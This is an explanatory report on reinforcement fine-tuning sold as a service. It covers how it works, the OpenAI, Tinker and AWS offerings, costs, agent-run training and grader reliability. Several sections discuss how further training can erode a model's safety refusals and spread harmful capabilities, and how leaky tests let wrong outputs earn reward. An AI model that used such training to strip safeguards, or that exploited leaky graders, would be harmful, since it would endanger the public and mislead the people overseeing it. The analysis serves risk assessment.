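# Reward-based training as a customer service: does it spread AI capabilities faster, and does it raise the risk of misuse?

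## How reward-based training works, and the argument about opening it to customers

Reward-based training, also called reinforcement fine-tuning, improves an AI model after its main training is over. The model attempts a task several times, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. At first, hardly anyone outside the AI laboratories used the method on large models. Since December 2024, companies have sold it as a service. The customer supplies the tasks and the grader, and the provider runs the training on its own machines.

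People disagree about whether that matters for safety. One side expects the services to help abilities, including harmful ones, spread faster from the few actors who first have them to many others, a process called diffusion. The other side argues that the grader, the tasks and the starting model limit what a customer gains, and that anyone can already download a capable model and train it without a service. Much of the disagreement depends on how the training works.

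### What further training changes

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by independent experts, defines parameters as what allows a model to process inputs and generate outputs. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the calculation again. The largest models have more than a trillion parameters, and developers first set them by training on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical post by Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a training service. Further training starts from the resulting values and changes them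 slightly, using far less data.

Supervised fine-tuning does this by imitation. Someone supplies questions with example answers, and the algorithm shifts the parameters so that each token of each example becomes more probable. In reward-based training the model writes its own answers, and the score decides whether the algorithm makes a given answer more probable or less. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, fits both methods into one expression, which in words reads:

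change to the parameters = average, over the answer's tokens, of coefficient × (the direction that makes that token more probable)

In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from a chosen set of examples and the coefficient is always 1. In reward-based training, the current model generates the text, and the coefficient depends on the score and can be negative.

A customer therefore needs a way to recognise good answers, but may not need to supply them. How much work that saves depends on the task. *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to its service, gives an example in which a model learns to answer security questionnaires from a company's policy document. The customer still has to write the correct verdict (yes, no or needs review) and a reference explanation for every question, because the grader compares the model's output with them. The customer does not have to write the reasoning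 that leads to those answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of training a reasoning model, argues for a further advantage of learning from scores, which is that the model may find approaches no human wrote down, whereas a model that imitates human solutions can get no better than those solutions. For this reason, DeepSeek's researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning for one version of the model, R1-Zero.

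The drawback of training on scores is that each score carries little information. An example answer corrects the model at every token. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a single score on an answer thousands of tokens long provides roughly one bit, or about a thousandth as much information per token as an example answer. Learning from scores therefore takes a great many attempts. The R1-Zero run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

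### One step of training

Suppose the task is to write a short program that converts dates from one format to another. This task is verifiable, meaning a machine can reliably check the result, in this case by running the program against a set of tests.

The software draws this task from the customer's set and has the model answer it, say, four times. The answers differ, because chance enters at every token. The grader runs the tests on each program. One passes and gets a reward of 1, and three fail and get 0. The algorithm then compares each reward with the average for the group:

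advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean here is 0.25. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards typically lie from their mean, is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or 0.433. The successful program therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. (Some software divides by 3 instead of 4 under the root, as statisticians do for samples, and arrives at +1.5 and −0.5. The signs and the proportions stay the same.)

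In the last step, the algorithm updates the parameters, using the advantage as the coefficient, so that the tokens of the successful program become a little more probable and those of the failures a little less. Then the software draws the next task.

With other mixtures of success and failure, the same formula gives these values:

| Successes in a group of four | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
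|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

The rarer a success or failure is among the model's answers, the more strongly it affects training. When all four rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *RePO* (2025), a paper on reusing earlier answers in training, links this problem especially to tasks that are too easy or too hard. OpenAI accordingly warns customers that the method cannot improve a model that has a success rate of zero or already gets top marks.

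When a model's chance of success is just above zero, the obstacle is cost. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will produce at least one success in about 15% of groups of 16 attempts, and in about 47% of groups of 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*. Whoever pays for the training can buy more attempts, but they won't help if the model has no chance of success.

The scoring is also coarse. Feng, Wang and colleagues point out in *Token Buncher* (2026), a paper on protecting models against harmful training, that all the tokens of an answer share one advantage. A program that passes because of a lucky guess gets the same reinforcement as a sound one, which is why OpenAI asks customers for tasks that are hard to solve by guessing. Two mechanisms keep any single step from changing the model too much. The algorithm gives no credit for pushing a token's probability beyond a set ratio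 to its earlier value, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a saved reference copy.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced the comparison of answers within a group. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict what score to expect. Using the group average instead saves the memory and computing power that the second model would take up.

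### Adapters, refusals and who holds the parameters

Hosted training is cheap partly because a provider can leave the large model's parameters unchanged. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. The adapted model uses W + γBA in place of a table of numbers W, where B and A are two thin tables whose product is the same size as W, and γ is a fixed scale. For a model with eight billion parameters, the thinnest possible adapter has about three million. One server can hold a single copy of the large model with many customers' adapters and run them all together.

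In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, even the smallest adapter learned as well from rewards as full retraining did. This is consistent with how little information a score carries. At one bit per attempt, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits, far less than three million parameters can store. The experiments covered only mathematics problems scored as right or wrong, so other kinds of task may need a larger adapter.

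A model's refusals, its trained tendency to decline harmful requests, are also stored in its parameters. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains this behaviour. OpenAI first uses supervised fine-tuning on answers that follow the safety policy, then refines the result with reward-based training. The reward originally depended on whether the model had correctly refused. In the newer scheme, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, one grader scores the answer's safety from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a plainly unsafe answer gets zero however helpful it is.

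Developers thus use the same kinds of training that customers can buy to teach models to refuse requests, and later training can weaken those refusals. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for measuring that effect, describes the usual commercial arrangement. The provider does the expensive safety training once, the model then gets a light second round of training on the customer's data, usually through an adapter, and the provider assumes that the refusals will survive. Harmless data can also weaken them, even if the customer doesn't intend it.

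It also matters who holds the parameters, because anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, whereas customers can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. Training services exist for both kinds. Thinking Machines Lab's service, Tinker, trains open-weight models. OpenAI's service for a closed model will accept no new training jobs after 6 January 2027, according to the company's *Deprecations* page.

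### The argument and the objections to it

The worry about misuse predates training services. In 2022, the researchers behind constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on feedback drawn from written principles, acknowledged that it also makes harmful systems easier to train. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on how techniques for controlling AI can also serve wrongdoers, cites this acknowledgment and adds that the danger depends on who has what kind of access. Anyone who can use a model can try to trick it into complying with a harmful request, but retraining it requires at least an interface that permits training, which training services provide.

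Chan, Bucknall and colleagues made the argument in economic terms in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023). They consider small groups that already have a motive for an attack but whose benefits and costs differ. Cheaper training lowers the costs, since a specialised model can coach the attackers, so more groups find an attack worth attempting. Defenders benefit too, but Chan and colleagues judge that the attackers' lower costs have the larger effect. They allow that better defences could reduce the total harm even if attacks became more frequent. Their argument requires suitable training data, and the models of 2023 did not seem helpful for their example, a chemical attack. They wrote about downloadable models but held that many of their points also apply to hosted ones.

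Applied to training services, the argument needs six premises, and each has its own objection.

1. Services remove a real barrier. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists what further training demanded before: an infrastructure team, one's own processors, working software and time to debug failed runs. Objectors reply that the barrier was already low for anyone with some skill. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, part of the documentation of a free training library, gives simple instructions for reproducing Thinking Machines Lab's adapter results without a service.

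2. Customers can supply adequate graders and tasks. OpenAI suggests starting with between several dozen and a few hundred examples, and Feng and colleagues count it as a major advantage for a wrongdoer that the method needs no written answers. The objection is that the knowledge to judge results in a difficult field is itself scarce. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained an OpenAI model to find out how dangerous it could become, and remarked that building some of the biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has.

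3. Training then adds useful ability. Objectors point to the zero-success rule and say that the method makes dependable what a model could already do now and then, which falls short of a new ability. DeepSeek's researchers take the more generous view, reporting that habits such as checking and revising its own work emerged in their model during training. Up to this point the chain bears only on diffusion, since nothing in it concerns harm.

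4. Some of that ability is harmful. Wallace and colleagues describe the relevant skills in biology and cybersecurity as dual-use: a wrongdoer might train for them directly, or they might arise as a by-product of training for ordinary scientific or security work. The objection here separates the loss of refusals from a gain in ability. A model without refusals will answer a dangerous question, but its answer may be no better than what the model could have produced before. Some objectors add that the skills a machine can score may not be the ones whose absence holds attackers back.

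5. Providers cannot reliably stop it. *SafeTuneBed* warns that harmful examples are hard to tell from innocent ones at the time of training. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, sets two positions of the AI companies side by side: they argue that guardrails make their models low-risk, and they promote customisation of those same models. Those who reject the premise say that a provider is unusually well placed to check, because the customer's data and grader pass through its systems. OpenAI, for instance, puts every training file through automated screening before it uses the file.

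6. The wrongdoer had no equally good alternative. This premise concerns marginal risk, the risk a product adds beyond what people could already do without it. Objectors cite open-weight models, which trail the leading closed ones by only several months according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda. Someone who trains such a model on private machines has no provider to get past. Against this, defenders of the premise can cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cautions that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase in overall risk.

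## What training services do for the customer, and what they cost

The argument that training services spread AI capabilities faster assumes that they remove a real barrier. Whether they do depends on what a team would otherwise have to supply itself and how much of that the provider takes over.

### What a team needs without a service

A team first needs processors with enough memory for the model. Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, has about a trillion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about two terabytes. If each processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, the team needs about 25 of them just to hold the model, and more to train it.

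The software is difficult because reward-based training mixes several kinds of work. Some machines generate answers, others run the grader, and others calculate the change to the parameters. The new parameters then have to reach the machines that generate the next answers. *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* (Anthony, 2026) quotes Sunil Arora, an engineer at Google Cloud, who for this reason thinks of the method as "a kind of a super app of AI". When the model is learning to operate a computer, calculating the rewards can require running millions of commands in sandboxes, environments sealed off from other systems.

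Attempts also take very different amounts of time. When Thinking Machines Lab trained the model Inkling 2 Small, half of the attempts finished within about eight minutes, while the slowest 1% took four hours or more, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026). Software that waited for every attempt to finish would leave most of the processors idle. Machines also break down during long runs, so the team needs to save copies of the training state, called checkpoints, and have a way to resume from them.

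According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026), building such a system for multi-step tasks takes weeks. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service that replaces this work, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty. But the experience of Tinker's first customers also suggests that the work is difficult. Thinking Machines Lab recalls that they were researchers who already had experience of further training and wanted to avoid the cost and complexity of managing processors. The service saved them labour but did not have to supply knowledge they lacked.

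### Two ways to divide the work

OpenAI's product ran the training after the customer uploaded the tasks, chose a grader from a fixed set of types (an exact text comparison, for example, or a score from another model) and started the job. OpenAI limited the method to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. It recommended the method for specialised tasks where experts agree on the ideal output, such as diagnosing a patient from a medical history. Customers could not change the algorithm or download the trained model.

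Thinking Machines Lab divided the work differently when it launched Tinker in October 2025. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025), Tinker handles scheduling, processor allocation and checkpoints, while the customer directs the training with short Python commands. The customer writes the training loop, a program that repeats the steps of training by calling four functions on Tinker's machines.

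For the earlier task of writing a program that converts dates, the customer's loop calls `sample` to get four answers from the model. The customer's own code runs the tests on them and works out each answer's advantage. The loop then sends the answers and advantages to `forward_backward`, which calculates the gradient, meaning how much and in which direction to change each parameter. `optim_step` makes the change, and `save_state` stores a checkpoint before the loop moves on to the next task.

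This arrangement gives the customer more freedom. Any program or model can serve as the grader, and the customer can change the formula for the advantage or mix in supervised fine-tuning. The grader can also stay on the customer's own machines, where the provider never sees it, which limits what the provider can check. But the customer has to know how to write a training loop. Thinking Machines Lab makes this easier with a free collection of recipes for tasks such as mathematics, coding, web search and forecasting, and has written documentation so that AI coding agents can use the recipes too.

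| | OpenAI's service | Tinker |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, scheduling, recovery from failures | OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Training loop | OpenAI | Customer, with recipes available |
| Grader | Customer, from fixed types | Customer, without restriction on type |
| Tasks | Customer | Customer |
| Where the trained model can run | OpenAI's servers | Tinker, or other machines after a download |

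The bottom row matters when a provider changes its plans. A customer who has trained an open-weight model on Tinker can download the checkpoint and run it elsewhere, but a customised OpenAI model stops working when OpenAI retires the base model it was built on.

### OpenAI's entry and withdrawal

OpenAI announced a preview of reward-based training for outside organisations in December 2024. In May 2025 it opened the service to organisations that had verified their identity, which could train o4-mini, a small reasoning model, for $100 per hour of training. OpenAI later offered reward-based training of GPT-5 to selected customers in a private preview.

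OpenAI began withdrawing the service less than a year after opening it. On 22 April 2026 it announced that it would shut down o4-mini and its customised versions on 23 October. On 7 May it closed its whole training platform to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it also shut out organisations that had not run a customised model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

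Reward-based training ended sooner than that last date suggests. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer pointed out that o4-mini was the only model available for it. By 18 November, o4-mini was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. This is consistent with a shutdown on schedule, although the list does not explicitly confirm one. GPT-5, the model in the private preview, will shut down on 11 December, and customised versions of a model follow the same schedule as the original.

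Customers who can still start jobs therefore have only older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI offers for training on example answers. OpenAI will also retire these models, on 14 January 2027, so a model that a customer trains on the last permitted day will normally work for eight days. Some customers may be able to keep a retired model running longer by buying dedicated capacity.

OpenAI gave operational and commercial reasons for these decisions, none of which concerned safety. It said it retired o4-mini, along with other old models, to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers why it was closing the platform. The email said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better and that writing a good prompt is now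 cheaper and faster than training, so fewer uses require training.

The way OpenAI withdrew also makes an urgent safety concern unlikely. Its policy allows it to retire a model at short notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave six months' notice for o4-mini, the normal minimum for a generally available model. Existing customers got eight months to continue training. The closure also covers supervised fine-tuning, which OpenAI had promoted in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), so OpenAI was not singling out reward-based training. OpenAI may have had further reasons that it did not publish. Customers on its forum guessed that it was short of processors, and one participant in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* suspected that it wanted to save money.

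Other people in the industry agree that most companies no longer need to train models. Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, slow and risky compared with the alternatives. Sawers reports this view in an article for Tessl, which sells tools for one of those alternatives, so the article warrants some caution.

The few usage figures suggest a small market with some heavy users. In February 2026 Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, extended support for fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers. By then, hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through customised versions, according to the Microsoft blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Hundreds is a modest number for models that Microsoft counts among its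 most popular. However, these figures cover use of the finished models and don't show how many customers trained a model with rewards.

### More services for open-weight models

While OpenAI withdrew, services for open-weight models multiplied. Tinker started with a waiting list and opened to everyone on 12 December 2025 (Thinking Machines Lab, *Tinker*). The same day, it added Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model with a trillion parameters. This let customers train a model that few of them could have fit on their own machines.

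Tinker launched with 14 text-only models. In Tinker's first year, Thinking Machines Lab added more than 20, and the range now runs from 4 billion to a trillion parameters. Most of the models accept images. Several arrived on Tinker the day their developers released them, so customers no longer have to wait for someone to adapt the training software to a new model. Businesses joined the researchers as customers, and they asked for speed, security and a way to run the finished models. Investors seem to expect growth. According to a Business Insider report relayed by 凤凰网, the company was negotiating in November 2026 to raise $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, up from $12 billion in July 2025.

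Amazon sells training in several forms. In December 2025 it announced reinforcement fine-tuning in Bedrock, its platform for running AI models. BusinessGhana's *AWS doubles down on custom LLMs* describes a design close to OpenAI's, in which the developer supplies a reward function or picks a ready-made workflow and Bedrock automates the rest. At the same event Amazon introduced Nova Forge, which it uses to build custom versions of its Nova models for business customers. In June 2026 it added training for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. The customer's agent can run on Amazon's machines or elsewhere, while Amazon's SageMaker collects the agent's attempts, trains the model and manages the checkpoints.

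OpenAI's exit has not ended the training of closed models. As Sawers notes, businesses can still customise Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud platforms. That does not mean they can train these models with rewards.

Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a service similar to Tinker, in which the customer writes the training loop and Together AI, a cloud company, runs the machines. The service's models include the Chinese open-weight families Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Together AI also sells a simpler service that runs the whole job, but it covers only supervised fine-tuning and a related method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Customers who want reward-based training from Together AI therefore have to write the loop themselves.

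Google's OpenRL goes furthest in removing the provider. Google released it as a research preview in June 2026 and later donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Anthony describes it as a training interface that a company installs on its own cluster. OpenRL is not a training service in the sense used here, because it handles much of the software engineering but users have to find their own processors.

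### What customers pay

Providers charge in different ways, which makes their prices hard to compare directly:

| Product | Unit | Price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o4-mini (from May 2025) | Hour of training | $100 |
| Tinker, Qwen3-8B (July 2026) | Million training tokens | $0.40 |
| Tinker, Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | Million training tokens | $1.50, or $3 for very long texts |
| Tinker, Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | Million generated tokens | $1 |
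| Amazon Nova Forge (December 2025) | Year | $100,000 |

The price for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, comes from the trade publication Forkast, which also mentions a minimum commitment of $10,000 for early users. The prices for Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters, come from 凤凰网. Amazon also charges by the token for training agents on SageMaker.

Suppose a customer trains Inkling 2 Small on 10,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each and an average of 1,000 tokens per attempt. Generating those 320 million tokens costs $320 and training on them costs $480, for a total of $800 plus a small charge for reading the questions. At OpenAI's old rate, $800 bought eight hours of training.

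Better starting models also lower the cost, because they need fewer training steps. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling 2 Small and its predecessor to analyse investments, using public records of companies' earnings calls. The new model needed 75 steps to reach the level the old one reached after 200, 凤凰网 reports. Thinking Machines Lab has also cut Tinker's prices.

These sums leave out the customer's own work of collecting the tasks, writing the grader and noticing when a run goes wrong. For many projects, that labour will cost more than the computing.

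### AI agents that run the training

An AI agent can now do part of that labour. In July 2026 Inkling wrote, ran and evaluated a training job on itself in 27 minutes, according to Forkast. In November Thinking Machines Lab published a longer demonstration, in which Inkling 2 Small trained a smaller model, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B. The task was to teach it to forecast series of numbers, such as weather readings and visits to Wikipedia pages. Proximal, a company that supplies AI training data, built the task for Thinking Machines Lab.

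The agent had up to 12 hours and $500 to spend on Tinker, and used 4 hours and 17 minutes and $426. According to 凤凰网, it wrote a test for the forecasts and prepared the training examples. It noticed that eight forecasts meant to be independent shared a random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, and corrected this. Then it compared supervised fine-tuning with reward-based training.

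Reward-based training made the results worse because it made the small model's forecasts overconfident. The agent stopped using it, added more recent data and continued with supervised fine-tuning. The finished model's forecasting error was about 15% lower than the original Qwen3.5-4B's on data from August and September that the agent had kept out of the training.

The demonstration is good evidence that an agent can do the routine work of a training project, including finding a mistake and dropping a method that fails, but weak evidence that agents can make reward-based training succeed. It is also a single run on the company's own test, and companies tend to publish their successes.

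A broader measure comes from PostTrainBench, a benchmark on which AI agents have to improve other language models through further training. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives these results for version 1.2:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 36.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 31.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 30.5% |

The comparison omits the strongest closed models, so the best agents may do considerably better. The availability of these four matters more for diffusion. Their developers publish their models' parameters, or planned to within a week in the case of Inkling 2 Small, so someone who lacks the skill to run a training project can download an agent that has some of that skill.

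### Why the most advanced training is getting more expensive

By contrast, Nathan Lambert, who leads the research organisation Trillium Labs and has long worked on open training methods, argued that complete post-training at the level of the leading AI companies is quickly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires (Lambert 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University on 20 November). Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after the main training. Lambert compared the situation with that of the main training in early 2023, and thought that enough money and commitment could solve the problem.

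Lambert supported this with estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic together use their computing power. Between early 2024 and the end of 2026, the share used for post-training and reward-based training rises from 5% to 55%, while the share used for main training falls from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are projections.

One cause is that the tasks have become much longer. Lambert showed data from Microsoft AI on a million attempts from a single day of training. The median attempt took 7 minutes for a math or science problem, 51 minutes for web research and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model typically went through 249 rounds of acting and reading the result. Graders add to the cost, because those for tasks without a checkable answer are often large models themselves. Some developers now also bear the cost of training a separate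 specialist model for each field and then merging their abilities into one model.

The reward-based stage of Inkling 2 Small's training used 2,048 processors for nine days and produced more than 17 million attempts, according to 凤凰网. That is about 442,000 processor-hours, which would cost $1.3 million at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Inkling 2 Small is behind the frontier. It scored 31 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46.

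Lambert's observation is compatible with the falling prices of training services, because a service customer buys something much smaller. Lambert is describing the whole sequence of steps that makes a leading general-purpose model, which longer tasks and additional stages make more expensive. A service customer adapts a finished model to one kind of task, usually by training an adapter, and competition and better starting models make this cheaper. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, service customers can start from the result of a million-dollar run and pay only for their own addition.

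Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, says a small elite of companies, including the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, continuously train models on their own products, using specialist teams and their own clusters of processors. According to Sawers, Voss thinks everyone else has turned to improving the prompts and tools around a model.

A customer with a narrow aim can face the same costs if the task is long. Lambert estimates that attempts lasting an hour or more probably use millions of tokens each. With one million tokens per attempt instead of 1,000, the $800 run on Inkling 2 Small would cost about $800,000 at the same prices. The actual cost could be lower, because much of the text in a long attempt comes from tools and costs less than text the model generates. It could also be higher, because Tinker charges double for training on very long texts. Either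 way, a small team can afford to train a model to answer short questions in one field, but training it to work on its own for hours takes a large budget.

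## The grader: what it must be able to judge

A training service provides the machines and much of the software, but the customer still has to supply a grader that can tell good attempts from bad ones. A run of the size priced earlier, with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, needs 320,000 grades. Nobody can look at every attempt, so the customer has to build their knowledge of the field into the grader beforehand.

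*FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, suggests how much that knowledge helps. It compared a language model's grades of finished work with those of human experts. Without a rubric, a written list of points to check, the correlation was a weak 0.20, where 1 would mean that the two sets of grades rise and fall in perfect step. With a rubric, it was 0.63.

### Five kinds of grader

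The times for people and experiments in this table are rough estimates.

| Grader | Time per attempt | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fraction of a second | Reference answers | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form |
| Code that runs a test | Seconds to minutes | Enough good tests | Passes wrong answers that the tests miss |
| Second model with a rubric | Seconds | The rubric, plus computing for every attempt | Passes plausible wrong answers |
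| Human expert | Minutes | The expert's time for every attempt | Experts disagree |
| Physical experiment | Days to months | Laboratory, staff and materials | Results do not carry over to the real case |

An exact-match grader gives 1 if the answer equals the reference and 0 if it doesn't. It takes almost no compute to run, but it may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. When a rule-based checker passes a mathematics answer, the answer is right at least 99% of the time. But these checkers pass only 86% to 93% of the right answers on average, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. In one audit, common checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference, depending on which of four configurations was used.

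Code that runs tests tends to err in the other direction, because a wrong program can pass if no test exposes the mistake. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that MBPP, a popular set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, while a later extension has 105. Tests for harder tasks have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to the scoring options in its service, limits such code to two minutes of running time and two gigabytes of memory, with no network access.

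A second model can grade answers that no simple program can check. In a sample log from OpenAI's service, a model grader took 2.7 seconds per attempt. Model graders can run on many attempts at once, but a slow one still lengthens the job. They are also usually too lenient. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, one passed 34% of the wrong answers and rejected 16% of the right ones. A rule-based checker on the same problems passed no wrong answers and rejected 10% of the right ones.

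Human experts are much more expensive. For *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, three experts scored six models' answers to 50 questions, at about $1.50 per expert per question. Even if $1.50 covered all six answers, or 25 cents each, grading 320,000 attempts would cost $80,000, a hundred times the $800 for computing in the earlier example. Experts also differ in the criteria they use. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people who independently wrote rubrics for business cases listed 10.7 criteria on average, and any two of them typically differed by 3.6. A shared rubric reduces the problem. The human graders in *FrontierFinance* used one, and their scores correlated at 0.97 with the lead expert's.

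Some questions can only be answered by experiment. *From Algorithms to Assets*, a review of AI in early drug discovery, describes toxicity tests on cells and animals as expensive and slow, and notes that different species can give contradictory results. A laboratory running 100 tests a day would need almost nine years to grade 320,000 attempts by a model. Anyone who wants to train a model on such a question therefore has to replace the experiment with a prediction of its outcome.

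### What OpenAI asks of a grader

OpenAI's guides list three conditions besides some initial success at the task. The first is that qualified experts agree. The customer should check whether experts working independently, with only the instructions and information the model will get, reach the same answers. If they don't, the customer should reword the task or split it into clearer parts. Otherwise the reward depends on whose opinion went into the grader, and similar attempts may get opposite scores. For example, OpenAI recommends using labels that experts have agreed on for assigning medical codes to diagnoses.

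The task must also fit the available graders. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* describes the method as unsuitable unless an available grader can score answers without a person's help. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried OpenAI's service in 2025 and listed its restrictions in *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*. A model grader had to be an OpenAI model with no further training, and a code grader could not call a model. The service also did not support tasks that took several rounds of interaction. Tinker has fewer of these restrictions.

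Finally, the grader must keep lucky guesses from scoring well. In OpenAI's security questionnaire, each answer is yes, no or needs review, so a model that guesses at random is right a third of the time. OpenAI's example bases half the score on the verdict and half on a model grader's assessment of the explanation. A lucky verdict with a worthless explanation scores 0.5 instead of 1. Other remedies are to add more categories or to ask for a short written answer.

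OpenAI also recommends smooth scores over a simple pass or fail. The explanation in the questionnaire can earn 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Partial scores make it less likely that all attempts in a group get the same reward, in which case the model learns nothing from them.

These conditions suit work with settled answers, such as extracting facts or applying complicated rules. They exclude much of the work that makes experts valuable, including answering open research questions on which careful people still disagree.

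### How false passes add up

Suppose a model gets 5% of its attempts right, and the grader passes 95% of the right attempts and 10% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 attempts, 500 are right and 9,500 are wrong. The grader passes 475 right attempts and 950 wrong ones, so only a third of the rewarded attempts are right.

The result changes a great deal with the false-pass rate, the share of wrong attempts that the grader passes:

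| False-pass rate | Right attempts passed | Wrong attempts passed | Share of rewarded attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 475 | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 10% | 475 | 950 | 33% |
| 20% | 475 | 1,900 | 20% |
| 30% | 475 | 2,850 | 14% |

At a false-pass rate of 10%, passing every right attempt would raise the share of rewarded attempts that are right only from 33% to 34%. The model's starting ability matters much more. If half of its attempts were right, 90% of the rewarded ones would be right without any change to the grader. False passes therefore make up the largest share of rewards when the task is hard for the model, which is where a customer has the most to gain.

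The model can still improve when two-thirds of its rewards go to wrong attempts. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Here the grader passes 14.25% of all attempts, so the average is 0.1425 and the standard deviation is 0.35. A right attempt earns 0.95 on average, for an advantage of about +2.3, while a wrong attempt earns 0.10, for an advantage of about −0.1. Right answers therefore still become more likely relative to wrong ones, but only about half as fast as with a perfect grader, which would give advantages of +4.4 and −0.2.

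Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a general rule:

J = share of right attempts that pass − share of wrong attempts that pass

In the example, J is 0.95 − 0.10, or 0.85. The mathematical model predicts that training improves accuracy when J is positive, has no consistent effect when J is zero, and reduces accuracy when J is negative. As long as J is positive, the grader's errors slow learning but don't change the final result. In experiments with a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, training switched between improving and worsening performance at J = 0, as predicted.

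Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training can tolerate a good deal of grading error. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on MBPP and reversed some of the test results. Reversing every result in a random 20% of the groups of attempts lowered the final score by less than one point out of 100. At 30% the loss was about two points, and at 40% performance dropped substantially. Because there were few runs and only 90 test problems, the true loss at 20% could be almost three points. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more harm. At a rate of just 10%, the best score fell from 90.0 to 86.4.

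The tolerance also depends on the model and the training setup. Gupta and Joshi report one study with a fixed training budget in which random errors reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

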